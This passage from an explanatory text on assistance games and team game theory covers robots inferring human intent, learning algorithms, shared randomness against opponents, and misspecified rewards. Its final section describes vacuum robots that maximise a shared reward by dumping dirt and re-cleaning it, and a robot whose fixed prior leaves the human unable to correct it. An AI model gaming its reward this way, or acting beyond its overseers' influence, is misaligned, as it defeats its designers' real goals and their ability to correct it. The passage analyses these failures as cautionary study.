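4. The robot still thinks Y more likely and completes Y. A block on top would only have confirmed its error.

A robot that expects the human to teach it will reason differently. If the human had wanted Y, they would have put the block on top to make the goal clear, so a block at the side must mean X. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a class of assistance games that includes this one, a single round of such best responses reaches an optimal equilibrium.

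Yet people may not know that the robot is reading their moves as lessons. With the same starting probabilities, the robot builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Human who teaches | Human who acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot that expects no teaching** | 20% | 20% |
| **Robot that expects teaching** | 0% | 40% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a robot should expect the human to teach, even if this model of the human is inaccurate, because it gives the human more control over the outcome. The table supports them when the human learns how the robot interprets moves, but when the human never learns this, the robot that expects no teaching makes fewer mistakes.

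The human and the assistant can also both learn over repeated play. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the human's preference may change each round and the assistant sees only the human's action. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, joint policies. But the human can choose the most useful of the assistant's possible responses, so an extra response adds less when good ones are already available. This makes the problem submodular, like the drones' photographs.

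Their algorithms use this structure to earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed joint policy would earn. Their paper also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share. The human's algorithm changes its plan rarely and the assistant's adapts quickly, so the assistant can keep up.

This guarantee assumes that the human runs the prescribed algorithm and that the assistant sees the true reward after each round. A person is unlikely to follow the algorithm, and an assistant may see only whether the person seems satisfied.

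### A team with an opponent

In a pure team game, a shared random signal cannot raise the highest J. It can help a team that faces an opponent, because an opponent who can predict the team will exploit it. Suppose two teammates each choose 0 or 1, while an opponent who wants the team to earn as little as possible guesses their choice. The team earns 1 if the teammates match and the opponent guesses wrong, and 0 otherwise.

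If the teammates choose 1 with independent probabilities p and q, the team earns pq when the opponent guesses 0 and (1 − p)(1 − q) when it guesses 1. The product of these payoffs is p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most ¼. The teammates reach ¼ by each flipping a fair coin. If they both follow one fair coin flip hidden from the opponent, they always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they earn ½. The advantage grows with the size of the team. Ten teammates who must all match can guarantee only 1/1,024 with separate coins, but still ½ with a shared one. If the opponent also sees the shared coin, the teammates earn nothing.

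If the opponent guesses at random, both teammates can always choose 0 and earn ½ without the coin. The coin helps only because the opponent can respond to the team's plan. Without the coin, the team can guarantee ¼ if it commits first and ½ if the opponent does. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove, under certain continuity conditions, that this gap disappears in games between two opposed teams if each team has its own shared randomness.

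In 1997, Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller introduced the team-maxmin equilibrium, the best Nash equilibrium for a team whose members cannot coordinate their randomness. In the guessing game, it gives the team ¼. Anagnostides and colleagues note that finding it is computationally hard in general, and that other equilibria can leave the team with much less. *Efficiently Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (2022) presents a method in which each teammate follows its own gradient while the opponent plays best responses. The method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time when the required precision is modest, but not necessarily the team's best one.

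Opponents can also make extra information harmful. Members of a pure team can ignore an extra observation, so it cannot lower their best J. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that extra information cannot hurt a team in a zero-sum game either, but it can when interests are mixed. In their example, two teams each want their average choice to be close to an unknown number x and to the other team's average. If a team matches x exactly, the other team gets a penalty of 2. When nobody knows x, both teams choose ½ and lose 1/6 on average. When everyone knows x, both teams match it and each loses 2.

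### A shared reward that is wrong

A team can maximise its shared reward and still do something its designers never wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a vacuum robot earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again.

Two such robots with a common reward would form a stable team. Suppose they earn 1 whenever either collects a load of dirt, and a room contains three loads. With γ = 0.9, collecting one load per step and then stopping earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If one robot tips out a load at every step while the other collects one, they earn a discounted total of 10. They gain nothing by stopping, either alone or together, so the Nash gap is zero and J is at its maximum. Stability is therefore no evidence that the goal is right, because every test of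 stability uses the same mistaken reward.

Let W be the value the designers care about. If J differs from W by at most ε for every policy the robots could use, including ones nobody thought of, the joint policy that maximises J loses at most 2ε of W, by the same steps as for agents with nearly identical payoffs. This guarantee fails if the stated reward is accurate only for some policies. A reward that is accurate for ordinary cleaning can be very wrong for tipping out dirt, and the robots' search for a higher J leads them to tip it out.

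Correcting only one agent's reward may leave a bad equilibrium in place. Suppose the designers of the 10/7/0 game discover that both playing A is really worth 1 and both playing B is worth 10. They give agent 1 the corrected reward but leave agent 2 with the old one. While agent 2 plays A, agent 1 earns 1 with A and 0 with B, so both playing A remains an equilibrium.

An assistance game avoids committing the robot to one reward, but a wrong prior can have the same effect as that commitment. Suppose the robot in the office-supply game is certain that θ is at most ⅓, although the human has θ = 1. No observation can raise its estimate above ⅓, so it makes 90 staples whatever the human does. The human's best response is to make two paperclips, and the pair earns 2 instead of 92. Neither has a reason to change, because the human cannot influence the robot and the robot is doing what it believes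 is best.
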